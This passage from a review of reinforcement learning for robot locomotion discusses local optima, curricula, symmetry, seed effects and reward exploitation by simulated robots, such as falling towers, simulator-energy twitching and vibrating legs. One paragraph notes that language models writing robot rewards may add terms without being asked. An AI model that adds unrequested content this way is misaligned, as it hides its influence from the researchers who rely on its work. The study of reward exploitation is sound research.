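Sripada and Warrier trained the robot in simulation with an ordinary reward, which favoured forward progress and an upright posture and penalised energy use, large actions and joints at their limits. The robot learned to step with its outer legs while the inner ones mostly hovered for balance. In other runs it learned a lopsided diagonal pace, in which one side stayed mostly upright while the other swung, and a twisting "frog hop". The hop only loosely resembles a frog's, and they did not compare the two.

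Rolling never emerged from changes to the reward alone. With a heavily weighted reward for spinning, the robot rocked in place. It rolled only after its outer hips were also locked at 90 degrees, which arranged the legs like the spokes of a wheel. The learned roll then closely followed the previously calculated one. A body can therefore permit a fast, efficient movement that the learner does not find. The reward may have contributed, because a rolling robot repeatedly loses the bonus for being upright.

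Robots trained on randomly uneven terrain consistently learned to walk. A rolling policy trained on flat ground stayed stable when the ground's height varied by up to ±1 cm, succeeded only about a quarter of the time at ±1.25 to ±1.5 cm, and failed beyond that.

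## How the learning process selects among solutions

Sripada and Warrier's robot could roll faster than it could walk, but changing the reward alone did not make it learn to roll. When Bellegarda and Ijspeert let a policy form its own gait, that gait usually used more energy than the best one they had imposed. A robot may not learn the movement that would earn the most reward, because training begins from a particular starting point and explores only some of the movements the body can make.

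### Why learning can stop short of the best movement

Gradient methods improve a policy through small changes. An untrained robot soon falls, which ends the episode, so it gets little experience of anything like walking. Standing still is easier to learn and can earn reward for a whole episode.

Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and at each step the robot receives a reward equal to its forward speed in metres per second plus a survival bonus for not having fallen. The table shows the total undiscounted reward for four invented movements.

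| Movement | Speed (m/s) | Steps completed | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 1 | Total with a bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Lunging forwards | 2 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 350 |
| Clumsy stepping | 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 225 | 825 |
| Walking | 1 | 1,000 | **1,000** | **2,000** | **6,000** |

Walking earns the most at every bonus. But without a bonus, a robot that cannot yet walk earns more by lunging than by stepping, so training may simply improve the lunge. With a bonus, standing still earns more than either. Suppose an attempt to walk succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends as clumsy stepping. With a bonus of 1, it earns more on average than standing still only if

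2,000p + 225(1 − p) > 1,000,

which means that p must be above 0.44. With a bonus of 5, p must be above 0.81. A robot that has learned to stand would have to become fairly good at walking before walking earned more. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, and a larger bonus makes it harder to leave.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, observed both failures in a simulated two-legged walker. They trained it with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, with ten seeds each, and tested every policy without the bonus. Training with a bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. The walker tended to fall forwards when trained without a bonus, and it balanced but never stepped when trained with a bonus of 5.

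The right survival bonus also depends on the learning algorithm. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) tested an algorithm that tries random changes to the policy's parameters and repeatedly adjusts them in the directions that score well. With the standard survival bonuses, it produced policies that kept the body standing still for a thousand steps, so the researchers removed the bonuses during training.

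Speed rewards can cause the same problem. Under the common reward term exp(−4e²), where e is the speed error in m/s, a robot that stands still when commanded to walk at 0.3 m/s still receives 70 per cent of the maximum. *CADENCE* (2026), a study of four-legged walking, used tracking terms that fall off more sharply for this reason.

The starting posture also affects which solution a policy learns. Reda and colleagues found that policies that set target joint angles easily get stuck standing still, because a single set of angles can hold the body up. To prevent this, they started episodes from a wide range of postures until the walker had learned a basic gait, then returned to the usual starting posture.

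### Support that the designer later removes

A curriculum is a planned change in the task, physics or reward during training, and it can help a learner get past a local optimum. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, attached invisible springs to the pelvis of each simulated body. The springs kept the body from falling sideways and pushed it towards the target speed. The researchers weakened the springs as the policy improved and removed them before training ended.

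Without the springs, the bodies usually learned to fall slowly or stand still. When Yu and colleagues cut the weight of the penalty on joint torque from 0.4 to 0.1, a simple biped could learn to walk without springs, but it moved jerkily and used about three times as much torque as one trained with them. An economical walk was therefore possible under the higher penalty, but the biped did not find it without help. Schumacher and colleagues addressed the same difficulty in muscle-driven models with an adaptive effort weight, which changes the reward instead of the physics.

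Support can also lead to the wrong habit. When Yu and colleagues replaced the sideways springs with two walls, the body learned to lean on a wall. As they moved the walls apart, it leaned further until it fell.

It isn't clear whether a curriculum should begin with more freedom or less. Reda and colleagues recommend starting with strong motors, which make it easier to discover a gait, and then weakening them to encourage natural movement. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite in *GPO*, restricting the range of actions early in training and then widening it, and they report better performance on legged robots.

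### Learning to walk under tilted gravity

In Yu and colleagues' study, the support mostly determined whether a body learned to walk at all. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether temporary help can also change how much energy a robot uses once it walks well.

Their idea came from McGeer's passive walkers, which get their energy from a downhill slope. They trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motors and a mass of 33 kg, on flat ground but tilted the direction of gravity forwards by an angle θ. This gives the robot a forward pull of

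F = m·g·sin θ,

and has the same effect as walking down a slope of that angle. At the starting tilt of 5 degrees, the pull is about 29 newtons. Over one metre it supplies 29 joules, about a fifth of the mechanical work that the motors of the ordinary trained robot did per metre at 1 m/s.

Training ran for 15,000 policy updates. The tilt stayed at 5 degrees for about the first 4,200, fell steadily to zero by about update 8,300, and stayed there.

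Choi and colleagues also added two temporary reward terms, which faded out with the tilt. One gave a fixed reward whenever the robot moved forwards at between 0.05 and 1 m/s, to encourage it to keep moving without requiring an exact speed. The other penalised positive work, the energy motors put into the movement, but not the energy they absorb when they act as brakes. For the last 6,700 updates, every version of the robot trained with the same reward under normal gravity.

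The table shows the average cost of transport over five seeds, measured after the help had ended.

| Temporary help during training | At 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 1.5 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.579 |
| Speed range | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.486 | 0.558 |
| Speed range and work penalty | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.455 | 0.510 |
| Speed range and tilt | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.534 |
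| All three | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.436 | 0.491 |

With all three kinds of help, the robot's cost of transport was 6.8 per cent lower at 0.5 m/s and 15.2 per cent lower at 2 m/s than with none. The robot followed speed commands about as accurately as it did without help. Nearly all of the reduction came from lower positive work.

Tilted gravity accounts for only part of the headline figure. Among versions trained with the same temporary rewards, it lowered the cost of transport by about 2 to 4 per cent. Adding the temporary work penalty on level ground lowered it by 5 to 9 per cent. The headline figure is therefore evidence for the whole training scheme, not for tilted gravity alone.

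Learning to step sooner does not explain the saving from the tilt. Robots without any help took about 7,000 updates to step reliably. Those with the speed-range reward took 1,700 to 2,600, and adding the tilt did not change this. The speed-range reward alone produced no significant saving, although it gave the robots thousands of extra updates to practise stepping.

The tilt worked best at about 5 degrees. At 8 degrees, one of three runs failed to converge, and the average work per metre was 37 per cent higher than at 5 degrees. When Choi and colleagues kept a 5-degree tilt throughout training and then tested the robot under normal gravity, its cost of transport rose at every speed and doubled at 2 m/s. The robot needed time to adapt to normal gravity after the tilt ended.

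### Separating the search from the goal

Most comparisons of gaits change the robot's reward, so a new gait could reflect a new goal. Here, the final reward and physics were the same in every version. If they had fully determined the gait, the versions should have become equally economical once the help ended. They still differed in economy after 6,700 more updates, about 38 days of simulated practice, so the way each version was trained had affected the result.

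The final reward helps explain how this could happen, because its energy penalty was very small. At 1 m/s, the robot without temporary help used about 147 watts, which reduced its reward by 0.003 per step, while accurate speed tracking could add 1. A 10 per cent energy saving would therefore raise the reward by only 0.0003. Other terms discouraged fast or abrupt joint movements, but gaits with noticeably different energy use could still earn almost the same reward. The more wasteful robots may have been on a nearly flat part of the reward landscape, with little to push them towards a better gait, rather than at a clear local optimum.

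The temporary work penalty had 25 times the weight of the permanent energy penalty, although it counted only positive work, so for part of training the robot had a stronger incentive to save energy. The experiment shows that an earlier goal can have a lasting effect, but it does not show that the effect would be as large if the final reward strongly favoured saving energy.

### Results on the real robot

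Choi and colleagues then trained a version that could walk in any direction, with and without an imitation reward based on 127 recordings of people walking. The imitation reward made up a tenth of the total reward and stayed in place throughout training. They tested one policy of each kind on a real G1.

| Direction | Recordings used? | Cost of transport without the curriculum | Cost of transport with the curriculum | Saving |
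|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | No | 0.581 | 0.555 | 4.5% |
| Backwards | No | 0.614 | 0.622 | −1.3% |
| Sideways | No | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.4% |
| Forwards | Yes | 0.521 | 0.436 | 16.3% |
| Backwards | Yes | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.1% |
| Sideways | Yes | 0.489 | 0.406 | 17.0% |

Without recordings, the 4.5 per cent saving in forward walking was within the spread between trials, so it does not show that the curriculum worked on hardware. With recordings, the savings in forward and sideways walking were much larger. But each figure came from only two to six walks, and testing one policy per condition cannot show how much the result depends on the random seed.

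In simulation, with three seeds, the curriculum alone lowered the cost of forward walking by about 4 per cent. Recordings alone lowered it by about 12 per cent, but the robot failed to make progress in 16 per cent of forward trials. Combining the two lowered the cost by 19 per cent and reduced the failure rate to 5 per cent.

The curriculum made the robot more energy-efficient, but Choi and colleagues found the robots trained with and without it difficult to tell apart by eye. The recordings produced the visible changes, including a more upright posture and a more natural arm swing. They also raised the ankles' share of the positive work done by the main leg joints from about 5 to 11 per cent, still far below the 40 to 50 per cent reported for people.

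### Symmetry as a guide

A body with matching left and right sides can still learn to limp. Yu and colleagues discouraged this by comparing the policy's action in each state s with its action in the mirror image of that state. They added this penalty to the training objective:

L = Σ‖π(s) − M(π(M(s)))‖²

Here π(s) is the policy's average action and M swaps left and right. If the robot pushes off with its left leg in one posture, the penalty encourages it to push off the same way with its right leg in the mirrored posture. The penalty still permits a gallop because it does not require both legs to move together. A simulated person carrying 10 kg in one hand also learned a lopsided walk that compensated for the weight.

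With the springs but without the mirror penalty, the biped learned more slowly, had a less symmetrical gait and used about 50 per cent more torque when walking. The penalty didn't directly reward low torque, but it seems to have steered the learner away from lopsided gaits that took more effort. Researchers would need results from many seeds to know how reliably it does this.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits*, used symmetry to train a Unitree Go2 robot to trot, bound, half-bound and gallop on command. Their reward penalised differences in joint angles between legs meant to move in step. Another rule reversed the footfall pattern when the robot moved backwards. At 0.5 m/s, the cost of transport was 1.10 with both, 1.25 without the reversal rule and 1.39 without the joint-angle penalty.

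The reward had no term for power, so the power saving was a by-product of better coordination. But the user set the gait by specifying the timing of each leg, and the joint-angle penalty stayed in the reward until the end. The study therefore shows that symmetry can improve the performance of a chosen gait, but unlike the tilted-gravity study, it does not separate the effect of the search from that of the goal.

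### The same reward with another algorithm

Algorithms explore and learn from experience in different ways, so they can produce different gaits from the same reward. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated G1 with a reward tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural-looking walk, but FastTD3, which reuses old experience and explores by adding noise to its actions, produced a gait with abrupt arm movements that was unsuitable for a real robot.

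When Seo and colleagues strengthened the penalties, FastTD3 learned a smooth gait, but PPO learned slowly and its robot walked too slowly. They suggest that each algorithm may need its own reward. They judged the gaits by appearance, so the result is evidence that the movements differed but doesn't measure how human either one was.

The choice of algorithm still affects the result when a humanoid learns by imitation. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compared three algorithms on a humanoid that copied 13 recorded movements, with five seeds per movement. With the same reward, PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, while SAC reached 1,260 and TD3 reached 1,080. However, all three used the same settings file, and tuning each one separately might have narrowed the gap.

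### Why runs with different seeds disagree

In Yu and colleagues' study, the four-legged body consistently learned to trot at a target speed of 2 m/s. At 7 m/s, it learned to trot or gallop, depending on the random seed. A researcher who had trained it only once at 7 m/s could easily have concluded that the reward favoured whichever gait appeared.

Comparing returns can help explain why training runs produce different gaits. Heess and colleagues found that some of the variation in their humanoid's gait came with differences in learning speed and final return, which suggests that the weaker runs had reached local optima. Other gaits differed but had similar returns, so they were probably alternative solutions to the same task.

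Even when training runs with different random seeds settle on the same movement, a better one may exist. *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020) trained a simulated one-legged hopper with ten PPO seeds and found that the runs tended to reach the same local optimum. Later runs avoided it when the researchers required them to behave differently from earlier ones. Running more seeds shows how reliably a method reaches a movement, but it may never reveal a better one if every run starts and explores in much the same way.

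Searching for variety can find gaits that ordinary training misses. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) trained a series of policies for a simulated running body, each encouraged to differ from those before it. The first, trained with ordinary PPO, had an average return of 2,343, and the next four had returns between 859 and 1,790. The later policies found different gaits but did not score better on average. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another search, for as many walking gaits as possible, regardless of how well they scored at first.

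### Building a run from a walk

In *GaitSpan*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that already being able to walk can help a robot learn to run, depending on how training reuses the walk. They began with a walking policy trained at speeds up to 1 m/s and extended it to jogging and running on five humanoid configurations.

The walking policy received a rhythmic signal that indicated where the robot was in its stride. Lin and colleagues kept this policy fixed and also ran it with faster or slower versions of the signal. One new network learned to combine the resulting actions at each commanded speed, and another added corrections. The robot could therefore change its rhythm and stride without losing what it had learned about balance.

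On Booster T1, one of the humanoids tested, training from scratch did not produce a coherent range of gaits. Continuing to train the walking policy directly damaged the original walk, and the robot ended up stepping in place. Keeping the original policy fixed prevented this and let the robot accurately follow commands for higher speeds.

The reward directly favored running, with terms for compressing and extending the legs and for having both feet off the ground. The result is evidence that an existing walk can make running easier to learn, but not that a reward for speed alone would lead to running.

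Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) specified even more in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*. Their curriculum introduced standing, walking and running in stages, and the policy received a label for the gait to perform, which also determined the reward terms. Liu and Lau first trained a simple two-legged model, then rewarded their humanoid for moving like it. That reward remained during the humanoid's training, so it changed the goal as well as the search.

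### What animals start with

A foal is born with a nervous system that evolution has already shaped, and it can walk within hours. The simulated G1 robot in the tilted-gravity study started with random network weights and, without temporary help, took about 40 of its roughly 85 days of practice to step reliably.

Some of that inheritance is in the spinal cord. Cats can still step on a treadmill after their spinal cord has been cut off from the brain, because circuits below the cut can produce the rhythm. Reflexes also adjust muscles without needing a command from the brain. Reda and colleagues suggest that these systems make learning easier by keeping the body within a useful range of states, providing suitable actions to choose from, and working at the right time scale.

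A learner starting from nothing has to discover all of this while repeatedly falling over. Designers often supply some of it, such as the oscillators in Shafiee and colleagues' robot or the reflexes in Zhou and colleagues' walking model. But a built-in rhythm does not necessarily change the final result. When Reda and colleagues gave a simulated hopper a signal marking its place in the movement cycle, it learned faster but reached about the same final return. The signal gave no improvement in another simulated body.

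Practice adds to what an animal inherits. Children usually crawl, pull themselves up and walk while holding on to something before they walk alone. This progression resembles a training curriculum with temporary support, except that nobody has to calculate when to remove the support. Children's bodies also grow and strengthen as they learn, whereas most robots train in a body of fixed size.

Evolution can also get stuck on a gait that is only locally optimal, because it works by modifying animals that already survive. But it tests many individuals at once, and a small change in behaviour that would make a robot fall might succeed in an animal whose body had changed too.

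Researchers could test how much the starting point matters by training the same simulated animal with and without an inherited rhythm, then fading the rhythm out. If the two versions kept different gaits under the same final reward, the inherited rhythm would have influenced which gait the animal learned as well as how quickly it learned to move.

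## Unnatural movement that earns the reward, and the terms added against it

A learner may move unnaturally because its search got stuck, or because it found a movement that earns a lot of reward but that the designer didn't intend. Researchers call the second case reward exploitation or reward hacking. In movement tasks, it has three common causes: the reward omits a needed penalty, the reward measures a stand-in for the real goal, or the simulator's physics are inaccurate.

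### Falling towers and twitching swimmers

Some of the best-known early cases come from simulated evolution, which can change the body as well as the movement. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. They became tall and rigid and fell over instead of growing legs, and some added a somersault to travel further. A 10 m pole that topples without slipping moves its centre 5 m sideways, averaging 0.5 m/s over the ten seconds with no effort. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. He later co-authored *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such cases.

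Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which closed that loophole but opened another. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air, and they scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers.

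Sims's swimmers exploited the physics instead. His simulator used Euler's method, which moves a body forward in small time steps as if its speed and acceleration were constant during each one. For a part that swings like a spring at frequency f, the simplest form of this method multiplies the energy by

1 + (2πf·Δt)²

at every step of length Δt. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a movement at 1 Hz gains about 4 per cent in energy over one second, while a movement at 10 Hz ends up with about 50 times as much as it started with. Sims's creatures learned to twitch small body parts quickly and shot through the water on this free energy.

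In a later simulation by Nick Cheney and colleagues, soft robots evolved to have very few cells, because the simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out, and these pushes moved the robots along.

### Costs missing from the reward

A reinforcement learner usually cannot redesign its body, but it can still exploit a missing penalty. Fu and colleagues saw foot tapping when the reward had no energy penalty, and Schumacher and colleagues used pain terms to guard against locked knees.

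In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) removed the penalty on waist twisting when training a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground. The penalty had come from a robot that turns using its hips, so it seemed not to apply. The humanoid then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. Nothing in the training log indicated a problem. The twisted policy had a higher reward than a later, corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8 per cent against 5.3).

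Bora explains why a neglected joint ends up at its limit. If no term depends on the joint's angle q directly, side effects on balance or speed decide the angle. Suppose that twisting always helps slightly, adding k to the reward per radian. The reward then keeps rising until the joint can turn no further. With a penalty of μ(q − q₀)², where q₀ is the resting angle, the best angle becomes

q = q₀ + k/(2μ),

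which lies inside the joint's range if μ is large enough. A person who walked like this would strain muscles and ligaments, but the robot's reward contained nothing equivalent.

### Stand-ins for the goal

Bora's humanoid crept forwards whenever it was told to stand. Its reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was exp(−4v²), where v is its actual speed in m/s, so it still received 85 per cent of the maximum at 0.2 m/s. Because the formula is flat near its peak, it also gives a robot most of its reward for standing still when it should be walking slowly.

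The loss is proportional to v² at low speeds, while the benefit of creeping, such as easier balance, can be proportional to v, so the benefit exceeds the loss when v is close enough to zero. If creeping adds 0.4 to the reward for each metre per second, for example, the reward is highest at about 0.05 m/s. A penalty proportional to v removes the incentive if its weight exceeds the benefit per metre per second. Bora added one with a weight of 1.5, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

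*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated person to hit a target about 3 m away with a ball that left its hand at a fixed moment. A policy rewarded only for getting the ball to the target ran towards the target carrying the ball and hit it in 93 per cent of trials. A policy also rewarded for resembling a recorded baseball pitch threw the ball and succeeded in 75 per cent. The researchers wanted a throw, but the task reward did not require one, and running was the more reliable way to earn it.

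A stand-in measure can also mislead the designer during training. Bora wanted the humanoid to lift one leg, and made the exercise harder whenever its average error over ten joints was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground. Its lifting hip missed the target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but this added only 0.03 radians to the average because the error was in one joint out of ten and lasted for about 30 per cent of the movement. The exercise therefore got harder at every check, although the robot had not learned to lift its leg. Bora's examples all come from successive versions of one simulated robot, so they show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

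### Errors in the simulator

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, rewarded a simulated Unitree A1 only for following speed and turning commands. It learned to move by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. It followed speed commands very accurately, but at 0.4 m/s its cost of transport was 14, or about 690 watts for a 12 kg robot. The researchers did not try this on the real robot because it could have damaged it.

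This happened because the reward left out effort and impact, and because the simulator's inaccurate treatment of contact let the vibration move the robot forwards. Adding a penalty can hide a simulator error without correcting it. Conversely, when Kordos and colleagues removed the limits on torque and joint speed, their policy began to exploit the simulator even with an energy penalty still in place.

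Language models now write some robot rewards, as Bora notes. These rewards can still omit a penalty or measure a stand-in for the intended behavior, and they have to work in the same simulators. They may also make human influence harder to trace. A model that has learned from descriptions of walking could add a term for left-right symmetry or foot clearance without being asked, so researchers would need to read the finished reward before concluding that the robot had discovered a lifelike gait on its own.

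### Discouraging particular faults

The mildest fixes penalise a fault without specifying the movement that should replace it. Escontrela and colleagues compared a robot rewarded only for speed with one trained on a widely used reward with 13 extra terms. These include penalties for torque, sudden changes of action, bouncing, collisions and hard footfalls, and a reward for long steps. A third robot had none of these terms but was rewarded for moving like a dog. The table shows each robot's cost of transport in simulation.

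| Reward in addition to following commands | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Resemblance to a recorded dog | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The hand-written terms removed most of the wasted energy, but they did not directly penalize power. The advantage of the dog recordings over these terms therefore does not show that recordings work better than a well-chosen energy penalty.

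Terms for lifting the feet specify a little more of the movement. The reward in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a training recipe for four-legged robots, heavily weights foot clearance and time in the air, and penalises force on the feet. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) found such terms necessary even for a humanoid already imitating recorded motion. Without a term for foot height or one against stumbling, the robot stepped faster and hit the ground with spikes of force that could have damaged it.

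*FT-WBC* (2026) goes further and rewards the robot for where it puts its feet. It uses a rule named after the roboticist Marc Raibert, which places each foot according to the body's speed, instead of requiring fixed pairs of legs to move together. The rule sets roughly where a foot should land but leaves the order of the footfalls more open.

These terms can be exploited too. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), a robot was rewarded for smooth movement, for not slipping and for keeping its feet on their previous targets. Standing still satisfies all three, so the designers had to add another term to prevent it.

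### Naming the gait

Some rewards specify the footfall pattern itself. Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025), in *Bridge the Gap*, trained a Unitree Go2 to cross a 13-metre bridge that bounces about twice a second. They obtained a trot, a pace or a bound by changing one term in the reward. For the trot, the term was

−[(FR ≠ RL) + (FL ≠ RR) + (all four equal)].

Each letter pair stands for a foot (front right, rear left and so on) and is true when that foot is on the ground. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore loses reward when one foot of a diagonal pair is on the ground and the other is not, and when all four feet are on the ground or all four are in the air. For a pace, the researchers compared the feet on the same side, and for a bound, they compared the two front feet and the two rear feet.

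The table shows how much of the time each policy matched the main patterns after training on a rigid bridge.

| Gait named in the reward | Trot pattern | Pace pattern | Bound pattern | All four feet down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 74.3% | 0% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Pace | 0% | 73.3% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Bound | 0% | 0% | 35.9% | 48.3% |
| Pronk | 44.7% | 0% | 0% | 40.1% |
| None | 40.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.7% |

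Adding a reward term for a specific gait did not guarantee that the robot would learn it. The robot trained to pronk never had all four feet in the air and moved in a trot-like way instead. The pronk term penalised it whenever its feet were not all up or all down, which was about 60 per cent of the time. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty averaged only 0.3 per step, while following commands perfectly earned 3, so the robot could still collect a high reward without pronking.

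The policy with no gait term is the most informative about natural movement, because its trot-like pattern came from the body and the rest of the reward, which still favoured a level trunk at a fixed height. Adding a trot term made the pattern clearer but increased power use from about 78 watts to about 100, averaged over the training and bridge conditions. Stasica and colleagues trained each policy with only one random seed, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

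Other rewards also set the rhythm of movement. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) describes a robot that can lift one leg to handle objects. Its reward specifies a trot on four legs and a cyclic bounce on three, with a fixed cycle of 0.4 seconds. The two-stage reward for the robotic fish similarly specifies the order of turning and accelerating, but not how each joint should move.

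### Copying a recording pose by pose

*DeepMimic* prescribes far more, because it rewards a simulated character for matching a recording throughout the movement. The researchers first fit a short clip, such as 1.26 seconds of walking, to the character's skeleton. The policy receives a number between 0 and 1 that marks how far through the clip it should be. Thirty times a second, the program compares the character with the clip at that moment and calculates

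r_imitation = 0.65·r_pose + 0.1·r_velocity + 0.15·r_hands and feet + 0.1·r_centre of mass.

Each part is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The pose part is exp(−2·Σθ²), where θ is the error in each joint's orientation in radians. If one joint is off by 29 degrees and the rest are perfect, the pose part is 0.61. The part for the hands and feet is exp(−40·Σd²), where d is the distance in metres between each hand or foot and its recorded position. If one foot is 10 cm out of place and the rest are perfect, this part is 0.67.

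When the character also has a task, the total reward is 0.7 times the imitation reward plus 0.3 times the task reward. A character trained with both rewards to kick a target hit it in 99 per cent of trials, compared with 19 per cent when trained with the imitation reward alone and 55 per cent with the task reward alone.

The clip also supplies starting postures. To learn a backflip, a character has to jump before it can discover that turning over in the air earns reward. Peng and colleagues therefore began each attempt at a random moment in the clip, including moments when the performer was upside down. They ended an attempt if the character's torso or head touched the ground. Without this rule, characters could fall over and imitate the recorded movement while lying down.

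Even a reward for resemblance can measure it poorly. The full method scored 0.79 out of 1 on the backflip. Without the varied starting postures, the character made a small backwards hop and stayed upright, but it still scored 0.73.

The same method taught a simulated *Tyrannosaurus* and a simulated dragon to walk from clips that animators drew. Their scores, 0.98 and 0.99, were as high as a simulated person's for ordinary walking. The method also reproduced a spinning kick about as closely under the Moon's gravity as under the Earth's. Imitation can therefore preserve a movement that no real body produced, or one that developed under different gravity.

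A reference motion still has to suit the robot's body. Bora wrote a leg-lifting motion by hand that respected every joint limit but put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot. Seven changes to the reward, starting postures and exploration failed to make the robot stand on one leg, because the pose was impossible to balance in. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of the foot.

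### Learning to score resemblance

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) replaced the pose-by-pose comparison with adversarial motion priors. The designer supplies a collection of clips of recorded movement but doesn't specify which one to follow or when. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the recorded movement from the policy's. Its input is two successive moments, described by joint angles, speeds and the positions of the hands and feet.

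Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to give recorded pairs a score D of 1 and the policy's pairs a score of −1. The policy then receives a style reward of

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²].

A pair that the discriminator confidently scores as recorded earns 1, a pair it cannot classify either way (D = 0) earns 0.75, and a pair it confidently scores as the policy's earns 0. The total reward weights this style reward and the task reward equally. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences, which the policy then has to correct. A further penalty keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply in response to small changes around the recorded data. Without this penalty, training fluctuated widely.

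With 434 seconds of recorded walking, jogging and running, a simulated person walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 m/s and ran at 4.5 m/s. Peng and colleagues conclude that this variety of gaits came largely from the recordings, although it resembles the gait changes that emerged in the energy studies. The task determined when the character used each recorded gait. When they supplied only walking clips, the character never ran, even when it could not reach the target speed by walking. When they supplied only running clips, it could not match low speeds.

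The policy can still learn movements that no motion clip contains. For example, a character trained on clips that included getting up from the ground learned to tuck into a roll as it fell forwards.

Escontrela and colleagues used the same method to train a dog-like robot, with 4.5 seconds of recorded motion from a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. The real A1 robot changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. The researchers compare this with the way animals change gait to save energy, and suggest that the robot inherited energy-saving habits that had evolved in dogs. This may be true, but the reward did not include energy, and the recordings already contained the gaits. The robot's change of gait is therefore much weaker evidence about energy than the changes that Fu and colleagues obtained without recordings.

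A reference can also come from something other than an animal. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) used a reference tripod gait for a six-legged robot, and the robot jittered and drifted without it. Liu and Lau also used their two-legged model as a reference, so any resemblance to human movement would be less directly built in. However, the model belongs to a family that researchers developed to describe how people and animals run.

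### Recorded motion for some gaits only

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a motion prior helps with steady gaits but holds back explosive ones. They used one for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, and switched it off for running and jumping. Their robot, a pair of legs with 12 motors, performed all five in reality. The reward is

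r = (1 − β)·α·r_style + β·r_task.

For walking, α is 0.3 and β is 0.8, so resemblance to the recordings can add at most 0.06 to the reward per step. It can add 0.18 for goose-stepping and nothing for running or jumping. The task reward for walking includes a speed term with a weight of 5, which can contribute up to 4. Unless the software rescales these terms, the recordings have only a small influence on the walk.

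Even without the recordings, the task reward for every gait includes matching joint angles that the researchers wrote by hand, so the robot is not free to find its own way to run. For running, the hip and knee follow a sine wave with a period of 0.4 seconds. For jumping, the researchers wrote a sequence of squatting, taking off, flying, landing and standing.

The evidence for the selective approach is also weak. Wu and colleagues state that it outperforms using the prior for every gait, but their training curves compare goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it. To test the claim, they would need to train the same gait with and without the prior. Their estimated success rates of 96 per cent for running and 83 per cent for jumping show that these gaits can work without recordings, but not that recordings would have made them worse.

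### When resemblance becomes an input

All these repairs are open to the objection that the gait looks natural because the designer selected it. If a designer keeps adding terms against whatever looks wrong until the gait looks right, the designer's knowledge of what walking looks like can shape the result even if no term mentions an animal.

How much this matters depends on what the study claims to have found. Suppose a designer tries 16 sets of weights and keeps the one with the most natural gait. That choice conveys at most 4 bits of information (log₂ 16), which is far too little to describe how a knee bends during a stride, but choosing between a trot, a pace, a bound and a pronk takes only 2 bits. A few rounds of adjustment could therefore determine which gait appears, while most of the detail still comes from the physics and the search. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from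 a matching type of gait more than the evidence from a close match in joint angles.

Designers can reply that their terms represent problems that real animals face. Animals tire, wear out their joints, hurt themselves when they land hard and trip when they drag their feet. None of this counts against a simulated robot unless someone writes it into the reward. On this view, a speed-only reward is no more neutral than one with penalties, because it suits an animal that cannot get tired or injured, and there is no reason to expect such an animal to move like a real one.

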